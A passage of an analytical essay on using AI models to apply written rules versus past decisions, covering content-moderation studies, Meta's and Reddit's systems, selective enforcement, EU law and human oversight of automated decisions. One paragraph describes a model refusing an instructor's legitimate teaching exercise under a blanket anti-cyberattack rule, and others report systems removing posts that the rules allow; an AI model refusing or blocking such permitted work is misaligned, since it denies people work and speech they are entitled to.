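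But the awards carry the same risk as the human-rights judgments. An arbitrator writes the award after deciding, and naturally describes the facts that support the result. A new case arrives as two sets of documents that contradict each other. A system could become very good at writing awards that sound right without becoming equally good at deciding which side to believe. The association could test this by keeping some old cases out of the training data, giving the system the original submissions from those cases, and comparing its drafts with the awards.

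The association would also need to test how well human arbitrators review the drafts. US courts can set aside an arbitration award only on narrow grounds, so the arbitrator is the main protection against a bad draft. An arbitrator who reads the draft before reaching a decision may find it persuasive just because it is fluent. The association could measure how often the draft changes the result by asking some arbitrators to decide the case before opening it.

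## Evidence from content moderation

Courts and arbitrators usually give reasons for their rulings, while content moderators decide far more cases and often record only whether a post stayed up or came down. But moderation allows a more direct comparison between written rules and past decisions, because platforms have plenty of both and researchers have given each separately to the same models.

### How a policy becomes a classifier

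In the older pipeline, policy staff expand a public rule, such as "no degrading insults", into guidelines for reviewers, with definitions, exceptions and instructions on when to pass a post to a specialist. Reviewers label posts by these guidelines, and engineers train a classifier on the labels. The platform then removes posts that the classifier scores above a threshold and sends less certain cases to reviewers, whose decisions can become new labels.

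According to *CoPE*, platforms mostly don't allow frontline reviewers to use discretion, and policy teams write their guidelines as black-and-white codes. But no guideline covers everything. Suppose the guidelines don't specify whether calling someone a snake is degrading, and one office always removes such posts while another always leaves them up. If the first office labelled 700 of the 1,000 "snake" posts in the training data, the classifier will score a new one at about 0.7. That score reflects how the company divided the work between the offices, not how degrading the word is. If the platform removes everything above 0.6, it will apply the first office's practice to all such posts.

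Chance also affects how classifiers label posts. *CoPE* cites research in which equally accurate classifiers gave the same post different labels because of small choices during development, such as the random numbers that started the training.

In the newer pipeline, a language model reads the policy each time it judges a post (the policy-as-prompt method). *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) describes a version that searches the policy for the passages most relevant to the post and gives them to the model. The question changes from "Is this hate speech?" to "Does this violate the hate speech policy?" But the search can cause its own mistakes. If a user quotes a slur to condemn it, and the search finds the ban on slurs but not the exception for condemnation, the model will probably remove the post.

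A language model that is given the written policy can still reproduce reviewers' habits. The platform may first train it on past decisions. Or staff may keep editing the policy until the model's verdicts match those decisions, so the text gradually comes to describe what reviewers did.

### An early test on Reddit

In *Watch Your Language* (2023), Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the written rules of 95 subreddits and asked it to moderate comments from each. For each subreddit, they sampled 500 comments that moderators had removed and 500 that had stayed up, from the 2016–2017 collection that Chandrasekharan's team had used to recover unwritten norms.

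The results are reported as precision, the share of the model's flagged comments that moderators had removed, and recall, the share of removed comments that the model flagged.

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the 95 subreddits | 83% | 40% |
| r/movies | 95% | 68% |
| r/askscience | 87% | 11% |

The model was usually right when it flagged something, but it missed most removals. It did worst in communities such as r/askscience, where moderators need to know whether an answer is good science. (The paper also reports an accuracy of 38.5% for r/askscience, worse than a coin toss. That is impossible on an evenly divided sample if most of the flags are right, so this sample was probably uneven.)

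Some of the misses may be due to how the researchers set up the test. They apparently used the rules as they stood in 2023, about six years after the removals, and a community can rewrite its rules in that time. They also gave the model each comment alone. When they retested the comments it had got wrong and included the comment being replied to, it corrected 35% of its errors. They didn't retest the comments it had got right, so the extra context might have led it to get some of those wrong.

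Performance also depended on the version of the model. With the same prompts and comments, median recall fell from 63% with the March 2023 release of GPT-3.5 to 40% with the June release, while precision rose from 75% to 83%. A platform that uses another company's model could therefore become much more lenient when that company updates the model, even if the platform's policy stays the same.

The researchers then tested the model on new comments from 62 subreddits in late 2023. Moderators removed only about 2% of comments on average, and the model's precision fell from 83% to 6.2%. Most of this drop occurred because removals were so rare. The median figures from the first test imply that the model wrongly flagged about 8% of the comments that had stayed up. At the same error rates, if moderators removed 200 of 10,000 comments, the model would flag about 80 of those and about 800 of the others,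 so its precision would be only about 9%.

### When the removals themselves are in question

Calling those 800 flags mistakes assumes that moderators saw the comments and approved of them. In practice, they may never have read them. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier study of Crossmod, a tool that flags comments for Reddit moderators. Moderators said they would have removed 95% of the comments that it flagged and they had left up. If the same were true of the 800 comments in the example, 760 of them would be violations, and the model's precision would be 840 out of 880, or 95%. The model and its verdicts are identical in both calculations. (Moderators may be harsher on a comment when it comes to them in a list of suspects, so 95% could be too generous.)

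Scoring a model by its agreement with past removals also rewards it for repeating mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that about one in ten of the company's removals was wrong. A model that applied the policy perfectly would therefore agree with only about 90 of 100 typical removals, and would score lower than a model that copied every past decision, including the mistakes.

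A platform's moderation log can include posts that broke no rule and omit posts that did. Majumdar and colleagues judged Bluesky posts for themselves and agreed that 84% of the posts the platform had labelled as harmful broke its policy. They also checked 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones and found violations in 35% of them.

Researchers who second-guess moderators can be wrong too. Two researchers read 244 comments from r/worldnews on which GPT-3.5 and the moderators disagreed. They agreed with the model on 48% of the comments that only the model would have removed, including one that called another user an idiot, and on 16% of those that only the moderators had removed. But outsiders may not know why a moderator removed a comment. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025), which extracts lists of words typical of removed comments, found many criteria that the communities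 had never documented.

Unreliable labels can also hide progress. In a separate test, Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 comments that five people each had rated for toxicity. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all scored between 71% and 73%, and the researchers suggest that larger models may have reached a plateau. However, when two people reviewed a sample of the comments that GPT-4 had flagged by mistake, according to the ratings, they agreed with GPT-4 on 28% of them. Wrong labels limit how high a model can score, so the raters' mistakes may explain part of the plateau.

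### The policy against past decisions

The study of Bluesky also contains the most direct test of the choice between rules and decisions. Majumdar and colleagues gave the same models either the platform's written policy or a set of its past decisions. The set had ten posts for each harm category, all labelled by Bluesky's own moderation system, and ten harmless posts. The researchers compared the results with their own labels using the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

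F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does badly on either measure gets a low score.

| Model | Random posts: policy | Random posts: examples | Lookalike posts: policy | Lookalike posts: examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 4 (free to download) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The lookalike posts are the unlabelled ones that resembled posts Bluesky had labelled. Because only 27 of the 1,000 random posts were violations, small differences in the first two columns mean little. The lookalikes include about 350 violations, and on those posts too, the models scored nearly the same with the policy as with the examples. With either one, they did much better than Bluesky's own system, which scored 0.22 on the random posts because it caught only 12% of the violations.

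Enforcers with similar scores can behave differently. Given the policy, Gemma 4 caught 67% of the violations among the random posts, and 42% of its flags were right. Given examples, it caught 92%, but only 31% of its flags were right. GPT-5.6 changed in the same direction, so both models were stricter with past decisions than with the written policy.

The researchers also tried choosing the past decisions most similar to the post under review, which is roughly how a lawyer uses precedent. This did much worse than using typical examples of each category, because the models flagged too many posts. They probably did so because all the similar examples were violations, while the ten harmless posts weren't chosen for similarity.

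Including examples also made Gemma 4 more than six times slower, mainly because the examples contained images, and labelling with GPT-5.6 cost 32 times as much. That gives a platform a practical reason to prefer the policy when accuracy is equal. But about a hundred examples in a prompt are a weak substitute for training on millions of decisions, so a model trained that way might still do better than one given the policy. The test may also slightly favour the policy, because the people who set the correct answers were applying Bluesky's categories.

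Those people mostly agreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa fell to 0.27 when two of them judged which model had made the better decision on posts where two models disagreed. One such post was an obscene insult aimed at both Christ and the reader. Gemma 4 labeled it intolerance, another model labeled it rudeness, and each cited a clause that fits. A platform that wants one answer for posts like this will have to choose it, because neither a better model nor a closer reading of the policy would resolve the disagreement.

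### Models built to take any policy

Chakrabarti and Willner reported in an early guide to policy prompts that general models were slow and brittle. They later helped build CoPE, a small open model made only for applying written content policies. It has 9 billion parameters and can run on a single consumer graphics card. They trained it on contradictory examples, in which the same post violates one policy but is allowed under another. A model that had only learned what hate speech usually looks like would get one of the two cases wrong, so CoPE has to use the policy's text.

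On policies and posts kept out of its training, CoPE scored an F1 of 0.91 for hate speech, compared with 0.87 for the much larger GPT-4o. On an outside set of hate-speech comments, the two tied at 0.84. CoPE's lowest score was 0.73 on harassment, where GPT-4o scored only 0.30.

The correct answers in most of these tests came largely from another AI system. A tool running on GPT-4 labelled each post under two differently worded versions of the same policy, and people reviewed mainly the posts where the two labels differed. If the tool misread both versions in the same way, the reviewers probably missed the error. The builders also excluded policies that required guessing an author's intentions or checking whether a claim was true, and kept only those clear enough to produce consistent labels. So the results show that a small model can follow a precise policy, but they provide little evidence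 about vague standards, where officials' judgment matters most.

This labelling method is useful beyond training because it can reveal unclear clauses in a policy. Earlier experiments found that rewording a policy can change a model's verdicts. The CoPE team made use of this by having a language model reword the policy without changing its meaning, comparing the verdicts under both versions, and clarifying the policy wherever they differed. Leaving content out does more damage than rewording it. When Kumar and colleagues removed the definition of toxicity from GPT-3.5's prompt, the model's recall fell from 84% to 13%.

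Other specialised models have done badly on real posts. Majumdar and colleagues tested Shieldstral, which its developers trained to accept different policies. Given Bluesky's policy, it flagged 34% of the random posts, and only 7% of those flags were right. The general model it was built from did considerably better. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, scored 0.14 with its own list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while the general model behind it scored 0.44. CoPE might have the same trouble outside its own tests, because it learned from policies in one standard format and Bluesky's wasn't written that way. It also reads only text, and its builders have tested it only in US English.

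### Reddit's Rules Hub

Reddit's Rules Hub uses AI models to read a community's rules and judge whether a post or comment breaks their "intent", according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). Reddit tested it in over 700 communities and planned a wider release later in 2026. The tool is optional, and Social Media Today quotes Reddit as saying that moderators can choose which rules it enforces, preview the results, read logs of its decisions and decide whether it removes a post or sends it to them for review.

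Rules Hub will take over enforcement from Automod, an older tool that relies on keywords, according to The Next Web (2026). In a community that bans spoilers, a keyword filter can catch comments that contain the word "spoiler" but not comments that give away the ending without using it. A language model can catch both kinds, and it can allow a comment that only asks whether a review contains spoilers.

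But a rule's intent isn't always clear from its wording. GPT-3.5 missed nearly nine in ten removals in r/askscience even when given the rules. Newer models know far more science, but they still can't apply unwritten customs, and many subreddits have no written rules. The 700 communities tested are also less than 1% of Reddit's 100,000 or more, and if they volunteered, they may have clearer rules than most.

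The review option could produce better evidence than old removals do, because a moderator looks at every flagged post and accepts or rejects the flag. These decisions can be used to measure the tool's precision, but not its recall, because moderators don't see the posts the tool didn't flag unless they also read a random sample of them. Moderators who choose automatic removal will learn about mistakes only from the logs and from users who complain.

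### Meta's newer systems

Language models took over about half of Meta's human review requests in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Meta planned to raise that to over 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The models learned from reviewers' past decisions, including decisions on appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta's enforcement therefore draws on both its written policy and its reviewers' past decisions.

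Meta published early results in March 2026, some of which depend little on how anyone reads a policy. User reports of accounts impersonating the most affected celebrities fell by over 80%. Another system found 5,000 attempts a day to steal people's login details that no review team had caught. A third stopped an account takeover by connecting a new location, a changed password and an edited profile, each of which looked harmless alone. These results are encouraging for fraud detection, where the difficulty is connecting facts, but they don't show how well the systems handle satire or reclaimed slurs.

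Employees describe much worse performance. In November 2026 several of them told the Guardian that the systems often miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and remove posts that Meta's rules allow. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises their account that some teams have half to two thirds of their former staff and that users find it harder to get a wrong removal reversed. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations.

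Both accounts could be true. The employees are anonymous, their colleagues are losing jobs to these systems, and nobody can calculate an error rate from anecdotes. But the employees see individual cases that don't show up in an average.

### What Meta's figures would need to state

The two percentages don't determine how many posts the systems get wrong. Suppose people remove 1,000 posts, 910 correctly and 90 by mistake. A system that finds 10% more violations removes 1,001 posts correctly. If the number of wrong removals falls by 13%, the system makes 78 of them. If the *share* of removals that are wrong falls by 13%, it makes 85, only five fewer than people did. And if "mistakes" includes missed violations, the two figures partly measure the same improvement.

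It matters even more who decided what counted as a mistake. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company compares its systems' decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers". If those reviewers also set the standard for the 13% figure, "fewer mistakes than humans" means that the AI agrees with senior reviewers more often than ordinary reviewers do. That is useful to know, but a system trained on reviewers' decisions may share the senior reviewers' habits, and any decision that followed a shared habit would count as correct.

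Meta's statistics show how much the choice of labellers can matter. The company has people label samples to estimate what share of views or posts involves violations. In late 2025 its estimate for nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewers' training and workflows. These changes moved the figure by around half, several times the 13% that Meta now reports as an improvement.

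The same problem affects a success that Meta credits to language models. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says these models helped cut nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026. But Meta had said in March that its next reports would also use AI to help with the measurement, so part of the fall could come from the new way of measuring. The independent accountants who examined Meta's earlier metrics warned, in an opinion published with Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), that different acceptable methods can give materially different results.

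The company would also need to say which cases the test covered. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter but on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement, so Meta measures errors separately for each. A single average would hide a high error rate in the smaller category. If 95% of 300 million spam removals were correct but only 60% of 5 million removals for violence were, overall accuracy would still be 94%.

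Languages raise the same difficulty. Meta says its newer systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, where the older ones covered about 80 languages, but this doesn't show how accurate the newer systems are. Suppose people make mistakes in 10% of decisions in every language, while the AI makes mistakes in 8% of decisions in the languages that account for 90% of posts and 15% in the rest. The AI's average error rate would be 8.7%, which is 13% lower than people's, but speakers of the less common languages would face 50% more mistakes than before. Meta's 13% figure and the employees' complaint about languages other than English would then both be correct.

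Meta estimates that, at the end of June 2026, about 91% of its removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label a sample of removed posts, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to break ties. The estimates combine removals by people and software, so they can't show which does better. They also leave out violations that stayed up. To support the claim about finding 10% more violations, Meta would need labels for a random sample of all posts, from people who didn't know what the AI or the first reviewer had decided.

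It should also name the model, because performance can differ between versions. Two releases of GPT-3.5 three months apart differed in recall by 23 percentage points. Meta recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark, according to The Decoder. Meta gave the same figures, 13% and 10%, earlier in the year and again in November, without saying which model produced them.

Finally, the figures would need to show how many mistakes remain after appeals. If people wrongly remove 1,000 posts and appeals restore half, 500 stay down. An AI that makes 13% fewer mistakes would wrongly remove 870, but if a smaller staff restores only 30% of them on appeal, 609 stay down.

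## Who decides when practice and text conflict

Even with complete figures from Meta, what counts as a mistake would depend on whose standard is used. Where officials have long ignored or softened a rule, their practice and the written policy set different standards, and an accuracy test can't settle which one to use. Two hypothetical cases show why neither practice nor policy should always prevail.

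In the first case, a 1936 city bylaw forbids drying laundry on balconies that face the street. Residents have openly done it for decades, and officials issued the last fine in 1971. The city then gives its bylaws and photos from bus cameras to a model that applies written rules. In the first week, the model finds 30,000 violations, all of them correct under the bylaw's wording.

In the second, street vendors must renew their permits every year, and a rule gives anyone who misses the deadline because of illness another 30 days without a fine. The clerks allow most sick vendors the extra time but quietly refuse it to members of an immigrant group they dislike.

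### A law that nobody enforces

The residents can argue that the city misled them. Some rented flats with no room for a dryer because nobody had enforced the bylaw in their lifetime. The council may also have left the bylaw alone only because it was dormant, so its survival is weak evidence that anyone still wants it. But an elected council passed it, and the officials who stopped enforcing it had no authority to repeal it. If a law lapsed whenever officials stopped enforcing it, they could cancel any law they disliked.

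Some legal systems let a law lapse through long disuse, a doctrine called desuetude. Scots law applies it to Acts the Scottish Parliament passed before 1707, if people have also long acted against them. Most US courts reject the doctrine, but West Virginia's highest court accepted it in 1992 for criminal laws that meet three conditions. The conduct must be wrong only because the law forbids it, people must have broken the law openly and widely for a long time, and officials must have had a conspicuous policy of not enforcing it. The laundry ban would probably meet all three.

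A case from Washington, DC, shows the danger of the doctrine. Laws of 1872 and 1873 required the city's restaurants to serve well-behaved customers of any race, but officials had not enforced them for generations when a restaurant turned away Black customers in 1950. Three years later the US Supreme Court held that the laws were still in force, because a failure to enforce a law doesn't repeal it. Restaurants had broken these laws openly and officials had conspicuously let them, so under West Virginia's test, whether the laws survived would depend on whether refusing to serve someone because of race is wrong in itself. That is a moral question, and no one can settle it by reading a decision log or the text of the law.

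A decision-trained model would in effect apply desuetude without checking any of the conditions. If its training data include photos of balcony laundry that drew no fine, it learns that the chance of a fine is close to zero. It would learn the same about an offence that officials never punished because offenders hid it, where there was no open violation and no policy of leniency. (A real log rarely mentions the balconies that nobody fined, so the result also depends on what the builder assumes about them.)

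A model that follows the written rules enforces every rule in its prompt, including those officials had stopped enforcing. To prevent this, the city has to review its bylaws before launch. It could list those with no recorded fine in 20 years, ask the council to confirm or repeal each one, and issue only warnings for the first few months of enforcing any that are confirmed. The warnings would give residents notice, but they wouldn't justify enforcing a pointless ban.

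### The freedom not to prosecute

Officials might reply that they never claimed to repeal anything and only used their prosecutorial discretion, the freedom to bring a case or drop it. US courts protect this freedom strongly. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that courts normally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce, although it left open whether they could do so when an agency's general policy amounts to abandoning its duties. German law generally requires prosecutors to act when they have enough evidence, with exceptions for minor offences. The same record of leniency therefore has more legal authority in the US than in Germany.

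Even where officials have wide discretion, dropping one case is different from changing the rule for everybody. A model trained on past decisions turns thousands of separate choices into a standing policy that no official adopted. English courts also require officials with discretion to listen to anyone with something new to say, and not to apply a policy rigidly. A model trained on either decisions or written rules could break this requirement if its verdict were final.

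Written rules can allow for leniency. Prosecutors in England and Wales follow a published code that requires them to decide first whether the evidence is strong enough, then whether a prosecution is in the public interest. A city could give a similar code, along with its bylaws, to a model that works from written rules. "Public interest" is a vague standard, so the code would need examples, but residents could at least read it and object.

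### An exemption withheld from a disliked group

The clerks' practice in the vendors' case is much harder to defend. The rule entitles sick vendors to the extra time, and nobody can fairly claim a right to rely on other people being mistreated. If the clerks suspect false sick notes, they can ask every vendor for better proof.

In law, selective enforcement means that authorities apply a rule to some people and not others on a forbidden ground such as race. In the classic US case, from 1886, San Francisco required permission to run a laundry in a wooden building. Officials refused about 200 Chinese applicants and allowed nearly all the others. The Supreme Court overturned the resulting convictions even though the ordinance itself was neutral.

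Later courts have made such claims hard to win. A US claimant usually has to show both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose. Since 1996, defendants who want to see prosecutors' files on race have first had to produce some evidence that the authorities could have prosecuted similar people of another race and did not, even though that evidence is often in the files.

A model trained on clerks' past decisions may copy their bias or accidentally correct it. Suppose 900 sick vendors from the majority and 100 from the immigrant group asked for extra time, and the clerks granted it to 90% of the majority vendors and 10% of the immigrant vendors. A model that can identify the group learns those two rates. If nothing in the file reveals the group, the model learns the pooled rate, 0.82, and a city that grants extra time whenever the estimate is above 0.5 will grant it to everyone.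 This corrects the bias only because the favoured group is larger. If the favoured group had 100 vendors and the other had 900, the pooled rate would be 0.18 and nobody would get the extra time that the rule provides.

The model makes a discriminatory effect easier to prove, because an auditor can rerun a file with only the vendor's nationality changed, as journalists could with Rotterdam's model. If the model infers the group from an address, the auditor has to vary that as well. Discriminatory purpose is harder to prove, since a model has none. A US claimant would probably have to show that the city chose the training data because it disadvantaged the group, and showing that the city knew about the disadvantage may not be enough. EU law is more helpful to claimants because its ban on indirect discrimination doesn't require intent, though the city could still try to justify the practice.

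A rule-reading model would give the extra time to every vendor whose file records an illness. The clerks could still discriminate by not recording sick notes from people they dislike, much as Florida's officers wrote down lower speeds for drivers they favoured. Checking the model's reading of the rule would not reveal this.

Practice can also favour a group unfairly. CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that campaigns against online antisemitism, complains that platforms enforce their rules inconsistently against popular accounts that repeatedly spread hate. If moderators have spared such accounts, a model trained on their decisions could learn to treat popularity as a reason for leniency.

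When a practice conflicts with the written rule, it needs approval from someone with the authority to make the rule, and a court must be able to overturn it if it violates people's rights. Asking whether officials would be willing to publish the practice doesn't settle every case. A city could announce that it ignores balcony laundry, and clerks could hardly announce that they cheat immigrants, but Washington's restaurants refused Black customers openly, and many people defended them. Engineers choosing training data have neither the rule-maker's role nor the court's, but if nobody else decides, their choice of data settles the conflict.

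### What a person needs to contest a verdict

A resident fined for hanging laundry on her balcony needs three things to contest the fine properly. She needs notice of the rule. The city published the bylaw in 1936, but decades without enforcement had made the published text misleading. She needs reasons that identify the clause and the facts, so that she can reply, for example, that the photo shows a flag, not laundry. She also needs a reviewer who will look at her evidence and can cancel the fine.

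EU law provides some of this, through separate laws with different scopes.

| Law | What it covers | What the person gets | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | A platform's restriction of a user's content or account | A statement of reasons and a route to complain | In full since February 2024 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | Protection from such decisions, with exceptions that require safeguards | Since May 2018 |
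| AI Act, Article 86 | Harmful decisions based on the output of listed high-risk systems | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Since August 2026, but see below |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems | Oversight by people | From December 2027 for most listed uses |

The Digital Services Act requires the most detail. A statement of reasons must give the facts relied on, the law or the clause of the platform's terms that the content broke, why the content broke it, whether the platform used automated means, and how to challenge the decision. Larger platforms must also handle complaints for free under the supervision of qualified staff, and can't decide them by automated means alone. Users can also take a dispute to an outside body, but its decision doesn't bind the platform.

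Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". It allows them when a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly agreed to them. When the decision rests on a contract or the person's agreement, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An agency therefore can't be sure of avoiding Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the model recommends.

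The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would then no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A Council draft appears to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In July, the law firm Freshfields expected agreement on the wider data package in the first half of 2027.

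Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also covers decisions in which a person takes part, as long as they are based on a high-risk system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects. The listed high-risk systems include those that decide on welfare benefits or help judges apply the law, but not those used for ordinary content moderation.

In July 2026, the EU postponed most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The amendment didn't postpone Article 86, which under the general timetable has applied since 2 August 2026. But it postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a company could argue that the right in Article 86 doesn't cover any system yet.

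High-risk systems already in use when the requirements start are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A welfare agency that installs one in November 2027 could therefore have almost three years before the requirements apply.

### Whether each kind of model can supply it

People get little notice of the standard applied by a model trained on past decisions unless the operator works out that standard and publishes it as a written rule. They get better notice from a model that reads the written rules if the operator publishes its whole prompt.

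It is also harder to explain the output of a model trained on past decisions. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain why a post broke a clause, and a score of 0.87 doesn't do that. A platform can train one classifier per clause, but this identifies only the rule, not the reasoning. It can also have a language model write an explanation afterwards, but that explanation may have nothing to do with the score.

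In 2025 the EU's highest court held that people have a right to learn how an automated system used their data, and that publishing a complex formula isn't enough. The court suggested that an explanation might show how different data would have led to a different result. A model trained on past decisions can show this by recalculating the score with different data. If the recalculation shows that the vendor would have got the extra time at a different address, the city has given her evidence for a discrimination claim.

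A rule-reading model can cite the clause and the facts, which is usually enough to let the person reply.

The reviewer has to come from outside either model, but the choice of model affects what the reviewer has to decide. If the standard is past practice, the reviewer asks whether officials usually fined people in this position, and the clerks' victims would lose. If the standard is the text, the reviewer asks whether this person broke the rule, and the residents with laundry would lose. To help both groups, a reviewer would need the authority to ask whether the city should be following the chosen standard at all.

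### How well people correct automated decisions

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can spot an algorithm's mistakes, and that most of the evidence contradicts this.

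One problem is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice, as the bail judges did when they overruled risk scores.

Explanations may not help. In studies that Green cites, they made people trust an algorithm more even when its advice was wrong, and sometimes even when the explanation was unrelated to how the algorithm worked. This is a problem for rule-reading models, whose main advantage on appeal is that their decisions come with reasons. A fluent paragraph citing clause 4 helps the resident see what to dispute, but it may also persuade the reviewer that the decision is correct.

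Some of the evidence is more encouraging. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors, and people do better if they reach a preliminary decision before seeing the machine's. Much of Green's evidence concerns people who check a prediction with no new information. But on appeal, a resident can bring a photo of the flag, and a reviewer can see that the model was wrong without any special insight into it.

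But appeals help only the people who make them. Suppose a city wrongly fines 1,000 people, 100 of them appeal, and reviewers cancel 80 of those fines. Although the reviewers decided 80% of the appeals correctly, 920 people still have a wrong fine. Australia's Robodebt scheme continued for more than two years after tribunals began correcting its calculations in individual cases.

The AI Act partly recognises the problem by requiring providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to stay aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that the duty falls on the company that builds the system, although the bias also depends on the conditions in which people use the system. The company can put a warning on the screen, but it can't give a clerk more than 30 seconds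 per case. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the duty will be hard to enforce, because proving that a reviewer deferred too much often requires knowing the right answer.

Green would move the decision up to the agency and the public. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any planned human review works, and win public approval. This suits the laundry bylaw, since residents would learn of the plan before the first fine. It would protect the vendors less reliably, because the public might share the clerks' dislike of them. Green also warns that human review can shift blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a bad facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators.

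### Proposals from 2026

Early in the pandemic, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, urged platforms to keep their new automated moderation transparent, easy to appeal and temporary. It now treats automation as permanent. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) sets out the group's eight recommendations. Platforms should use automation to help moderators rather than replace them, disclose when they use it, and audit it for bias, especially in less common languages and conflict zones. They should also audit outside suppliers and publish assessments of how their moderation affects human rights. Lawmakers should neither require automated moderation nor dictate platforms' design choices to favour particular speech.

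The EFF wants users who appeal to be able to add context and get a prompt decision from a human moderator. The right to add context answers part of Green's criticism, because the moderator would have information that the model lacked. A moderator who sees the model's verdict first may still defer to it, and the EFF's recommendation doesn't address this.

In October, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, opened a public consultation on guidance for the whole industry with *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), and it is still collecting views. The Board sees possible benefits in language models, including fewer wrongful removals and better explanations to users. It also lists risks such as bias, invented facts and a poor grasp of sarcasm and coded language. It had earlier called for independent oversight while Meta adopts these models.

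The consultation's questions cover which cases should go to people, how users should learn about and appeal a model's decisions, and how to test and audit the systems. None directly addresses what a model should do when moderators' practice differs from the published rules, though auditors would have to settle that before they could count errors. The Oversight Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so its report could draw on evidence that outsiders lack.

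## Ways to combine decisions and rules

An agency can use both its written rules and its decision log, because each supplies something the other lacks. A council or a platform's policy team has the authority to decide what is forbidden, and it does so by writing the rules. Officials' decisions show how those rules apply to cases such as a toy car, a thank-you comment or a fridge that was open for a delivery. Judges in common-law countries similarly read a statute together with earlier rulings on it.

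*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instructor who wants help with an exercise in which students attack a simple website the instructor hosts. A model that follows a rule against helping with cyberattacks would probably refuse. A few decided cases about teaching exercises would show that it matters whose website is the target and whether the attack would work elsewhere.

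Past decisions and written rules can also correct each other. If officials spare someone whom no clause exempts, they may be showing favouritism. If they never apply a clause to guide dogs, the clause may be too broad. The rules also limit which features of a past case count, so a model can learn from a fine without treating the restaurant's address as a reason for it. The methods below differ mainly in who reconciles the decisions with the rules, and when.

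### Retrieving similar past cases

The most direct method is to look up old cases whenever a new one arrives. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, turned lawyers' use of precedent into three steps:

1. Software converts each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that cases with similar meanings end up close together. It then retrieves the 15 past cases closest to the new one.
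2. A person or a language model marks each retrieved case as a precedent, or as irrelevant because of some important difference.
3. The new case gets the most common decision among the chosen precedents. In a tie, the closest precedent decides.

One study compared past cases with written guidelines, using comment removals in three subreddits and toxicity ratings by two groups of people. In four of the five groups, people using past cases matched the recorded answers 16 to 23 percentage points more often than people using written guidelines. For GPT-4 Turbo, the gain was 21 to 33 points in the same four groups. In the fifth, r/AmItheAsshole, neither people nor the model improved significantly.

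The gains for people depended on the precedents being binding. In the four groups that had improved, participants who saw the same cases but could decide freely did no better than with the guidelines.

However, the correct answers for the subreddits were the moderators' own past decisions, which favours a method that copies such decisions. The human result for r/Coronavirus is also based on only ten comments. The experiment compared cases alone with rules alone, so it doesn't show what happens when a model gets both.

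Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested combining written rules with past cases in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. They used two models, Jev and Laya, that read ordinary text but return a choice and a probability instead of a written answer. Each model had to decide whether a post broke a rule and, if so, which one. The table shows how often the whole answer was right with the complete rules alone, and with the rules plus the five most similar past cases.

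| Test | Jev: rules | Jev: rules and cases | Laya: rules | Laya: rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large subreddits | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Wider Reddit test set | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate-speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

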